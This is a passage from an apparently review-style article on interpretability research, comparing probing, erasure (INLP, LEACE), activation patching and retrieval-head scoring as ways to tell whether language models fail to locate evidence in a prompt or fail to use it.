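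Lu and colleagues' main comparison was between the accuracy of the best layer's probe and the share of prompts the model answered correctly. On the key-value task, the probe on some layer always gave nearly perfect predictions, even when the model answered wrongly or replied that the information was missing. On the document task, the best probe was less accurate, but it was still more accurate than the model's answers at every position.

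Probe accuracy also differed by layer. On the key-value task, it rose through the early layers and was perfect by layer 13, with items in the middle of the prompt taking longest. On the document task, accuracy for middle documents peaked and then declined. Lu and colleagues repeated this task with 35 to 50 documents and found that answers were less accurate for positions where probe accuracy peaked later (p < 0.00005). They left out positions where probe accuracy never exceeded 60%.

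### From a position to an answer

A probe can predict the answer's position correctly even when the model has located it too roughly to pick out the right value. The 11 positions in the key-value task are about ten pairs apart, so the probe needs only a rough location. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over pairs 46 to 54. A probe could easily tell position 50 from 40 or 60, but the model would still have nine candidate values to choose from. Under the definitions used here, that is a locating failure, because the model never separated the right value from the other eight.

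Even an exact position only locates the evidence. The model still has to copy a 36-character identifier, and the last token of the prompt produces only the first piece of it. A mistake partway through the identifier happens at a position the probe never read. The two accuracies are also on different scales, because guessing gives the probe 9% and the model practically nothing. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document is distinct from being able to cite from it.

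Choosing the best of about 30 layers after seeing the results slightly inflates the probe's accuracy, although luck can't produce near-perfect accuracy on this many prompts. A bigger problem is that the model answers from its last layer. If a middle layer encodes the position more clearly than later layers do, the best layer's accuracy overstates what information was available when the model formed its answer.

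The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on many thousands of labelled examples of this exact question, whereas the model received only an instruction. A fairer comparison would ask the model for the document's number instead of its contents. If the model gave the right number but the wrong answer, it could report the location and the failure came after that step.

Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the states either. The gap in accuracy shows that, on many prompts, the probe finds the position but the model answers wrongly. If a probe is right on 90% of prompts and the model on 60%, then the probe is right and the model wrong on at least 30%. But the gap doesn't show that the model uses the position signal, even when it answers correctly.

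Activation patching could test that. A researcher would run the model on two prompts with completely different identifiers, the first with its 20th value as the correct answer and the second with its 70th. The last token's state at the probe's best layer would then be copied from the first run into the second. If the second run returned the second prompt's 20th value, later layers would be using the position. If it returned the first prompt's 20th value, the copied state would already contain the value itself. If it still returned the second prompt's 70th value, the position decoded by the probe at that layer would probably have little effect on the answer.

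The identifiers in the key-value prompts are random, so the model can find the position of the right pair only by matching the requested key, and the last token's state can contain that position only if attention brought it there. The result therefore shows that the model had matched the key at least approximately in most of the failed prompts. For those prompts, this rules out the simplest locating failure, in which the model misses the relevant region altogether.

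The correlation between late peaks and wrong answers arguably also favours a locating explanation, because if the position becomes available only in a late layer, few layers remain to retrieve the text. But the late peak may not cause the wrong answer, since a hard-to-reach position could cause both.

The best hint of a use failure comes from an appendix, where Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first token of the correct answer. When the relevant document came last in the prompt, that token's score rose sharply around layer 20, well above its level for other document positions, but by the last layer it was lower than for any other position. This evidence at least concerns the answer itself, but it is observational and has the weaknesses of the logit lens described earlier.

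### Checking that the probe did not learn the task itself

The standard check on a probe is the control task, the random-label test from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

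| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. In the two linear rows, layer 1 has the higher accuracy and layer 2 the higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that probes use it as a shortcut to the part of speech. This matters for anyone who compares layers, as Lu and colleagues did, because the layer where a probe is most accurate may be the one where a shortcut is easiest to read.

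A control has to match the shortcut available to the probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) patched states from a model's written-out reasoning into a run that answers directly, then trained probes to predict which states would make that run answer correctly. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state occurs. One of their controls gives every state at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only each position's success rate. Over 25 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.84, against 0.62 and 0.55 for the controls, so position explains only a small part of the result. One probe on Qwen 2.5 7B, for a task about judging causes,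 failed, scoring 0.52, slightly below the control with random labels.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticize control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, arguing that there is no real difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. A network computes its states from the input sentence, so the states can't contain more information about a property than the sentence does, and under a mild assumption they contain exactly as much. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can and measure only how easily the information can be extracted. The argument has less force against the probe in the key-value task, which reads only the last token. The full prompt always determines the right position, but attention still has to carry that information to the last token.

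Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The conflict stemmed from an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone and not the representation.

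*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. Determining whether the model uses that property requires a separate test.

### Erasing the decoded property

To test for use, a researcher can erase what the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the directions it used from BERT's vectors. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the removal is

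$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

which leaves the vector with no component along $u$. They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

Removing any directions from a vector may lower BERT's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If this lowers accuracy as much as removing the property does, there is no evidence that BERT used the property. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy starts high.

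| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
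| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing the most common label would give, but erasing this information did not hurt performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much erasing a property hurt performance, though six is a small sample for a correlation. A null result at one layer also doesn't rule out an effect at another. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, erasing phrase boundaries from some middle layers lowered its accuracy.

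The random control is useful only if the erasure is precise, and INLP's often is not. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on three of the properties. For syntactic relations, INLP used 779 projections on vectors with only 768 dimensions. Word prediction fell to 8.7% after INLP and to 4.7% after random removal. Random removal also lowered it more than INLP did for detailed parts of speech, so on this evidence neither property passed the test.

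They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label, based on the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for the rest. Removing the 41 directions for syntactic relations lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. BERT does seem to use syntactic relations, but erasing them lowers accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results.

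Erasure can go wrong in other ways:

- **Correlated properties.** Word position correlates with grammatical role, for example, so erasing one may damage the other. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a probe gave weight to other features even in a set-up designed to favour learning only the intended one. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the true labels back and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for syntactic relations, so that erasure had removed other information as well.
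- **Surviving information.** INLP removes only what a linear probe can read. After Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.
- **Unnatural states.** An English subject is singular or plural, and no sentence corresponds to a state in which its number has been erased. The later layers may therefore receive a vector unlike any they normally process.

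Replacing a property with another value avoids the last problem. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on whether BERT matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. Separate probes scored how completely each method changed the subject's grammatical number and how well it preserved the number of another noun in the sentence. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preservation. A method that uses the same kind of classifiers to push the state towards the opposite value scored 1.00 and 0.72. No method was reliable in every layer, and the scores depend on probes, which might also handle erased states badly.

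A null result can be ambiguous when the erasure removes too few directions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating its internal state. Linear probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke the rules, but removing the probes' directions had no more effect than removing random ones. The network may not use this information, or it may hold copies along other directions, since the intervention removes only one direction per probe from a 512-dimensional state. Because such copies can remain, Elazar and colleagues kept removing directions until new probes failed.

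For the key-value task, the equivalent experiment would erase the position of the requested pair from the last token's state, on prompts the model answers correctly. If the model still answered correctly, and new probes could not recover the position from later layers either, then the answer would not depend on the position that the original probe reads. The probe's success would then be poor evidence that the model "knows" the position but doesn't "tell".

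### An image model that counts objects

Probing and patching the same states lets researchers directly compare what can be read from those states with what affects the model's output. Huang and Chang did this in the object-counting study mentioned earlier. Their model, a 12-layer vision transformer, divides an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the others, and the model takes its answer from that token. They trained the model further on synthetic images of 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles, each filling whole patches, until it counted perfectly on both training and test images.

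For patching, they used pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and another with only A. They copied the state of a single token from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model's answer changed between 1 and 2. For probing, they trained linear classifiers to predict the total count from a single token. They used 100 images for each count and trained on three quarters of them.

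| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object B or the empty patch in its place | Early | Poorly | Yes |
| Object A | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object A | Final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The early-layer result is unsurprising, since copying B's token in effect adds an object to the image. Object A is in both images, so copying its token adds no object. Yet copying A's state from a middle layer of the two-object run changed the model's answer for the one-object image from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed the answer for the two-object image from 2 to 1. A's token must have carried information about the rest of the image. In the final layers the pattern reversed, and a probe could read the count accurately from object tokens, but copying those tokens had no effect.

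Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 image pairs, but the patches often restored only part of the count. In one pair, the full image had a rectangle and three squares, and the other had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token from the full image into the other changed the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) and had no effect in layers 9 to 11. Also copying one square's token raised the answer to 3 in layers 6 and 7, but copying the tokens of any two squares along with the rectangle's never raised it to 4. This fits the idea that middle-layer object tokens carry a rough signal of the total rather than an exact count.

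It also helps explain the mismatch in the middle layers. The probe had to pick the exact count from ten options, whereas a patch only had to push the answer from 1 to 2, which a vague signal for "more than one object" could do. The probe was also linear and apparently had only about 750 training examples, fewer than the 768 numbers in each vector. A probe for "one or several", trained on more images, might have worked well on those tokens.

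The final-layer mismatch is better supported, and part of it follows from the architecture. After the last attention step, nothing can move information from an object token to CLS, so the count in that token can't affect the answer, however readable it is. This is the clearest case of a model not using decodable information, and that model makes no counting errors.

The CLS token in the middle layers is the closest parallel to the last token in the key-value task, since both collect information for the answer. A probe could read the count from CLS there with about 90% accuracy, but replacing the CLS state did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information from the object tokens into CLS, which would override the patched state. Patching CLS together with all the object tokens would test this. If they are right, a probe that succeeds at a middle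 layer may be reading a provisional value that later layers replace.

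## Attention heads that fetch text from the prompt

In the key-value task, information about the position of the right pair could reach the last token only through attention. The same is true of any other evidence in a prompt, so researchers have looked for the attention heads that carry it. They can then remove the candidate heads and see whether the model still finds the evidence.

### Scoring heads by what they copy

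Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, first posted in 2024, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. One sentence gave the best thing to do in San Francisco as eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. While the model wrote its answer, a head earned credit for each token that came from the hidden sentence, provided that the head's largest attention weight was on that same token in the sentence. The retrieval score of a head $h$ is

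$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set for which the head earned credit. A head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests, with prompts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence at ten different depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1.

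Only about 3–6% of heads passed this threshold in the models they tested, from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. Further training hardly changed which heads did the copying, since the scores in a base model and its chat or long-context version had correlations above 0.8. The correlation between families was close to zero, which is unsurprising because nothing makes a head in one model correspond to the head at the same layer and position in another. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* reports a similarly small set of retrieval heads in models that take in images.

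Wu and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads. A long-context version of Llama 2 7B scored 63.6 on the hidden-sentence test without its top 20 heads, compared with 94.7 without 20 random heads. Without the top heads, the model still wrote fluently but invented answers such as "go to the beach". On questions about recent news articles, removing 100 retrieval heads from Mistral 7B lowered its word-overlap score from about 56 to 32.3, and removing 100 random heads made almost no difference.

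The contrast was weaker on school maths with written reasoning. Mistral solved 45.1% of the problems when intact, 2.0% with 100 retrieval heads removed and 21.3% with 100 random heads removed. More than half of the loss from removing retrieval heads could therefore be general damage from removing so many heads.

### What a head reads and what it writes

The retrieval score depends on where a head attends, and it counts only literal copying. Suppose a story mentions that Yuki lives beside the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. A head could attend to "Kiasma" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Yuki". This would not raise the head's score, because the token it attends to differs from the token the model outputs.

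Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by what they write towards the answer. Their method, LOCOS, starts with the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ from reading position $j$, and measures how far it points towards the correct token $y$:

$$\phi_j = a_{i,j}\,(x_j W_V W_O) \cdot u_y$$

Here $u_y$ is the part of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ that produces the logit for $y$. Depending on what each head writes, one with an attention weight of 0.30 on the right word can get a $\phi_j$ of about 0, and one with a weight of only 0.08 can get 1.3. LOCOS then compares the hidden sentence $S$, which has $n$ tokens, with the rest of the $N$ tokens:

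$$\text{LOCOS} = \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j - \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin S} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales the contribution of the rest of the prompt down to the length of the hidden sentence. In an illustrative case from Gema and colleagues, a 12-token sentence in a 3,000-token prompt contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, so the score is 4.7 − (12 / 2,988) × 58.3, or about 4.5. A head's final score is the average over the answer tokens in all the trials that the model got right.

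To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced the query of each top head with its average query, so that its attention no longer depended on the content of the question. They used 800 new questions from NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the hidden sentence share few words, and gave each answer a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. Qwen3 8B scored 0.401 when intact and between 0.358 and 0.402 when they did the same to random heads.

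| How the heads were chosen | Score without the top 5 | Score without the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score, from literal copying tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score, from NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Although the model scored zero, it could still name the country a city is in, answer popular trivia questions and add or subtract two numbers about as well as before, so it had not stopped working altogether. The 50 heads can't be necessary for all reading, because the model has to read both numbers from the prompt to do the arithmetic.

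Measuring what heads write accounts for only part of the improvement. Gema and colleagues also tried a version of LOCOS that uses the attention weight $a_{i,j}$ in place of $\phi_j$. Removing its top 50 heads lowered Qwen3 8B's score to 0.148, about halfway between the results for the retrieval score and LOCOS. On Gemma 3 27B, the heads chosen by the attention-only version mattered more than those chosen by LOCOS: removing 20 of them left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

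This test also risks being circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the correct token's logit, so removing them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. As a control, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mostly from outside the hidden sentence, and performance stayed near the baseline. However, a head can also get a negative score by reading the hidden sentence and lowering the correct token's logit, and removing such a head should not hurt performance. The control would be more convincing if it included only heads that raise that logit by reading other parts of the prompt.

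LOCOS also does not account for what later layers do to a head's output. When Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of Qwen3 8B by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten were also in the LOCOS top ten. They advise treating the top LOCOS heads as collectively important.

Literal copying is also too narrow a criterion for multilingual models. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence in one language and asked for the answer in another. They credited a head when its largest attention weight was on the source word being translated. In Qwen2.5 7B, only 2 of the top 15 heads for English, German or Swahili were also among the top 15 for copying. Removing 25 of these translating heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on reasoning tasks by 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 points for 25 copying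 heads, even though the tasks required no translation. Patel and colleagues also found that the text became less coherent, which may explain some of the extra loss.

These results make it harder to separate locating evidence from using it, because a head that reads "Kiasma" and writes towards "Yuki" fetches the evidence and moves the model towards the answer in a single operation.

### Reading the request before fetching the answer

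The terms "locating stage" and "use stage" suggest that a model first finds the evidence and then works on it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) tested this order with activation patching on 18 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They built ORION, a collection of 15 datasets whose prompts each contain a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as naming the city where it takes place.

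Suppose one prompt tells a story and asks for its city, and a second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. Variengien and Winsor copied the residual stream at the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. For Pythia 2.8B, the result depended on the layer:

- **Before layer 13:** the model answered the second prompt as usual, with "Bob".
- **Around layers 15 and 16:** it answered "Paris", which is the first prompt's request applied to the second prompt's story.
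- **After layer 27:** it gave the first prompt's answer, the city in the other story.

The middle result, called request patching, shows that the copied state contained the request but not yet the answer. The later layers then fetched the answer from whichever story was in the prompt. The patch worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state apparently encoded the question's meaning rather than its layout. Request patching succeeded in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, where success meant that the expected answer received at least 70% of its usual probability.

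This is similar to the patching test suggested above for the key-value task, and it gives good causal evidence that later layers use what the last token holds. It also changes the order of events, because on these tasks much of the processing at the last token happens before the model fetches the evidence, and little seems to remain afterwards. If the middle layers encode the request incorrectly, the later heads may work perfectly and still fetch the wrong item. That counts as a locating failure under the definitions used here, but a better search mechanism would not fix it.

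The order may differ for harder tasks. Each request in ORION is for a single attribute, and the answer is one token. A question that requires calculating something from several retrieved values would need more processing after the fetch. Variengien and Winsor also included only combinations in which the model was right more than 70% of the time.

The division into layers did not hold for individual heads. One family of heads in Pythia 2.8B helped fetch the city only when the city had a particular name, such as Cusco. Wu and colleagues had seen a milder version of this selectivity in their long-context Llama 2 7B, where 12 heads were active on every test and others were active only for certain text.

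*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) found the same order of layers by a different method, tracing an output's logit backwards through the network and assigning each head a share. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads that respond to the instruction were mostly in the middle layers, and heads that retrieve the answer were later. Removing 20 of the heads the method linked to the prompt hurt performance about as much as removing 100 chosen by attention. It also hurt answers to questions with no supporting document, probably because some of these heads process the question itself. A drop in performance after removing "retrieval" heads can therefore come from a failure to understand what to retrieve.

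### Whether attention explains an answer

Several of these methods rely on attention weights, but researchers have long disputed what these weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small networks with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explain an output, very different weights should produce a different output. For each input, they searched for the weights that differed most from the learned ones while changing the output by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. They found very different weights for many inputs and concluded that the learned weights were only one of several equally plausible explanations.

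Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search treats the weights as free numbers. In a real network, the same parameters compute the weights for every input, so finding a separate solution for each input doesn't show that any trained model could behave that way. They instead trained a second full model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the resulting weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the original claim remained unproven. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the method to question answering and inference tasks, where it failed to produce different attention at all.

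*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that the second test severely limits the alternatives the second model can find, because it forces that model to copy the first one's predictions, including its mistakes. Jain and Wallace asked whether an output could stay the same under other weights, while Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether a model could learn such weights. Jain and Wallace's question is more relevant to deciding which stage caused an error. If the answer would be the same with the attention elsewhere, high attention on clause 14 is poor evidence that the model based its answer on that clause.

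Attention may also be similar for right and wrong answers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model that had to avoid a certain word. Where most of the failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These figures are averages over all heads, so attention could still differ in a few important ones.

### Copied text and remembered facts

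Models that answer from retrieved documents still sometimes contradict them. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *ReDeEP* that this happens when attention heads that copy text fail to get the document's information into the answer and late MLP layers add too much from the model's memory. They studied Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a set of responses in which human annotators had marked the unsupported statements.

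They measured the two parts separately:

- **Use of the document.** For each head and each output token, they took the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights. They averaged the final-layer vectors of those tokens and measured their similarity to the vector of the output token.
- **Use of memory.** They applied the logit lens before and after each MLP layer and measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed.

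The document score was higher in truthful responses than in unsupported ones for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and late MLP layers changed the predictions more in unsupported responses. A detector combining the two scores had an AUROC of 0.746 on RAGTruth, slightly above the best alternative at 0.729. The scores contain some information about errors, but they only indirectly measure what Sun and colleagues want to distinguish. An MLP layer can change a prediction by processing text that attention has just fetched, without adding any stored fact. Attention heads are also involved in recalling stored facts, since Kahardipraja and colleagues found heads whose removal mainly hurt answers from memory.

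Sun and colleagues also tested their account by intervening on the model. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise, and separately multiplied the output of five late MLP layers by ten. Truthful responses were less likely after either change than after the same change to nearby components. This shows that disrupting these components can harm a correct response, but not that they caused the incorrect ones. A second intervention strengthened the copying heads and weakened the MLP layers whenever the detector flagged a likely error. GPT-4o rated the resulting responses more truthful overall, but because the heads and layers were changed together, we can't tell from the improvement which had caused the errors.

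Sun and colleagues separate the two failures most directly in an appendix. For unsupported statements, they found the passage that received the most attention and asked GPT-4o whether that passage could reveal the conflict. GPT-4o judged that it could in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually attends to the right information and loses it later.

That conclusion needs more support. The paper doesn't report how often a randomly chosen passage would pass the same test. A statement about a hotel's opening hours would probably draw attention to the passage on opening hours even if the model never picked up the times. The check also covers only where the heads read, not what they write, so some of the 77.5% may still be failures to locate the evidence. That figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on failures to use the evidence in this sample than as an estimate, and even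 that limit depends on GPT-4o's judgments.

### From necessary heads to particular errors

If removing a head causes errors, the model depends on that head for the task, but this doesn't show that the head failed when the intact model made an error. The intact model could have fetched the right text and then mishandled it, or processed the question incorrectly before fetching anything. If removing a head causes no errors, the intact model may still use that head, because backup heads can compensate for its removal.

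The way researchers choose retrieval heads widens this gap. LOCOS scores only trials the model answered correctly, and the retrieval score gives credit only for tokens the model copied successfully. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, come closer to showing what the heads carry. They removed retrieval heads from three models that were extracting facts from company filings, then put back the outputs those heads had produced in the intact run. This recovered much of the lost probability of the right answer, and restoring other heads did not, but the experiment repaired only errors caused by the ablation itself.

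There is less evidence about errors that arise naturally. Wu and colleagues examined where retrieval heads attended when an intact model failed. Sometimes the heads attended to the wrong part of the text. When the model invented an answer, they attended mostly to the first few tokens of the prompt, which often receive a lot of attention but contribute little. Both patterns suggest that the model failed to locate the evidence, but Wu and colleagues did not redirect the attention to see whether the answer changed.

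In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B questions with 20 documents each, one of which contained the answer. Among the questions the model could answer from that document alone, the head most focused on relevant text gave the document an average attention weight of 0.290 when the model also answered correctly from all 20, and 0.106 when it did not. In the failures, another document usually received more weight. Increasing the weight on the right document in 20 heads that focus on relevant text raised accuracy over all test questions from 59% to 91.6%. Doing the same in 20 random heads had almost no effect.

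This is good evidence that many of the errors involved too little attention to the right document. But the model scored only 84.7% when it received the right document alone, so the intervention did more than remove the need to search. On at least 6.9% of the questions, it led the model to a right answer that the model could not give from that document alone. It may have strengthened the evidence's influence enough to overcome a weakness in using it, so the gain overstates the share of pure locating failures. The intervention also required knowing which document was right. A learned version without this requirement raised accuracy only to 67.1%.

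Variengien and Winsor repaired a different kind of error, which they caused by inserting misleading text into stories. The text made Pythia 12B name the wrong city and cut its accuracy to 15.5%. Replacing the model's middle-layer state with the state from a clean prompt that asked the same question raised accuracy to 97.5%. The copied state contained the request but not the right city, so the later layers must still have been able to fetch the city from the altered prompt. In most of these errors, the misleading text had evidently disrupted the request before the later layers used it to fetch a city.

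A researcher could test the contract error in a similar way by running the model on clause 14 alone, saving the outputs of its retrieval heads at the last token, and copying them into the failed run on the full contract. If the answer changed from 30 to 60, the later layers could use the evidence once they received it. The reverse test would copy the heads' outputs from the failed run into the short one. If that changed the answer from 60 to 30, those outputs would be enough to produce the error.

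## Reporting a value assigned earlier in the prompt

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) used a staged decomposition, a probe, activation patching and a repair to study the errors that intact models make on a simple task. They conclude that small language models often hold the right value but output a different one.

In the two-key version of the task, the prompt sets KEY1 = [apple], continues with filler, sets KEY2 = [banana], adds more filler and asks for KEY1 by ending with "KEY1 = [". The next token should be "apple". In the harder first-value version, the prompt gives the same key three values in turn and asks for the first. Every value is a single token from a list of about 50 words, so a random guess from the list is right about 2% of the time. The distance $k$ is the number of filler tokens between the evidence and the question. In the main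 experiments, the filler also repeats a competing value, such as "banana", 12 times.

### Sorting errors by the output scores

Karim and colleagues sort the errors using the logits for the next token. Let $C$ be the list of candidate words, $V$ the right one and $z(x)$ the logit of token $x$:

$$\text{GateGap} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x)$$

$$\text{ValueGap} = z(V) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \neq V} z(v)$$

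If GateGap is positive, the model outputs one of the candidate words. If ValueGap is positive, the right word scores higher than the other candidates. A gating error (Stage 2A) is a wrong answer with a negative GateGap, and a binding error (Stage 2B) is a wrong answer with a positive GateGap. Both are labeled Stage 2 because the model is assumed to have encoded the right value in an earlier Stage 1.

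Suppose "apple" has a logit of 11.0, "banana" has 12.8, and every other candidate has less than 10. The highest-scoring token outside the list is a line break, with 12.0. GateGap is then 12.8 − 12.0 = 0.8, and ValueGap is 11.0 − 12.8 = −1.8. The model outputs "banana", which is a binding error. If the line break had a logit of 13.5, ValueGap would still be −1.8, but GateGap would be −0.7 and the failure would count as a gating error.

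These labels describe the incorrect token a model produces but don't identify what caused it. A model that never located the first assignment could easily answer "banana", so a binding error can be a failure to locate evidence.

| Model | Task | Distance | Accuracy | Gating share of errors | Binding share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Two-key | 256 | 10.7% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
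| Qwen2.5 3B | First-value | 256 | 4.3% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Two-key | 256 | 27.6% | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | First-value | 256 | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Two-key | 256 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | First-value | 256 | 80.1% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Two-key | 2,048 | 38.5% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | First-value | 2,048 | 0.1% | 46.1% | 53.9% |

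Each row covers 800 prompts. Karim and colleagues report that binding errors make up 65–100% of errors on the two-key task, but their table gives 59.8% for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, and Gemma's 100% is based on about four errors. The shares also depend heavily on the filler, which the researchers chose in order to induce binding errors. When the filler was a single repeated token, gating errors made up 79.2% of Qwen2.5 3B's errors on the two-key task at 256 tokens and all of them at 1,024.

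Some gating errors are more plausibly use failures. In another variant, the prompt assigns a value to only one key, and the competing word appears only in the filler. At 256 tokens, Qwen2.5 3B answered 24.0% of these prompts correctly but scored the correct value above the other candidates on 90.7%. So on most of its errors, the model ranked the correct value first among the candidates but output something that wasn't a candidate.

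The results also concern small models. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) asked 39 models for the first value of keys that the prompt kept reassigning. With 50 assignments per key, the models averaged 96.0% accuracy, and beyond that point larger models stayed more accurate. The prompts did not repeat a competing word in filler, so the two tasks are not equally hard.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a related task, asking for the latest value of each key, and found that wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same key. They call this interference and distinguish it from difficulty searching, because the target's place in the prompt is well defined. But as in the key-value task, a model that can't tell the right item from similar ones has not located the evidence.

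### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues support the claim that models hold the right value with an argument from information theory. The mutual information $I(V;X)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about the right value $V$. With 50 equally likely values, the uncertainty is $\ln 50$, or 3.91 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Let $H$ be the model's internal state at the last token and $Y$ the candidate with the highest logit. The available information is $I(V;H)$, the used information is $I(V;Y)$, and routing efficiency is their ratio:

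$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

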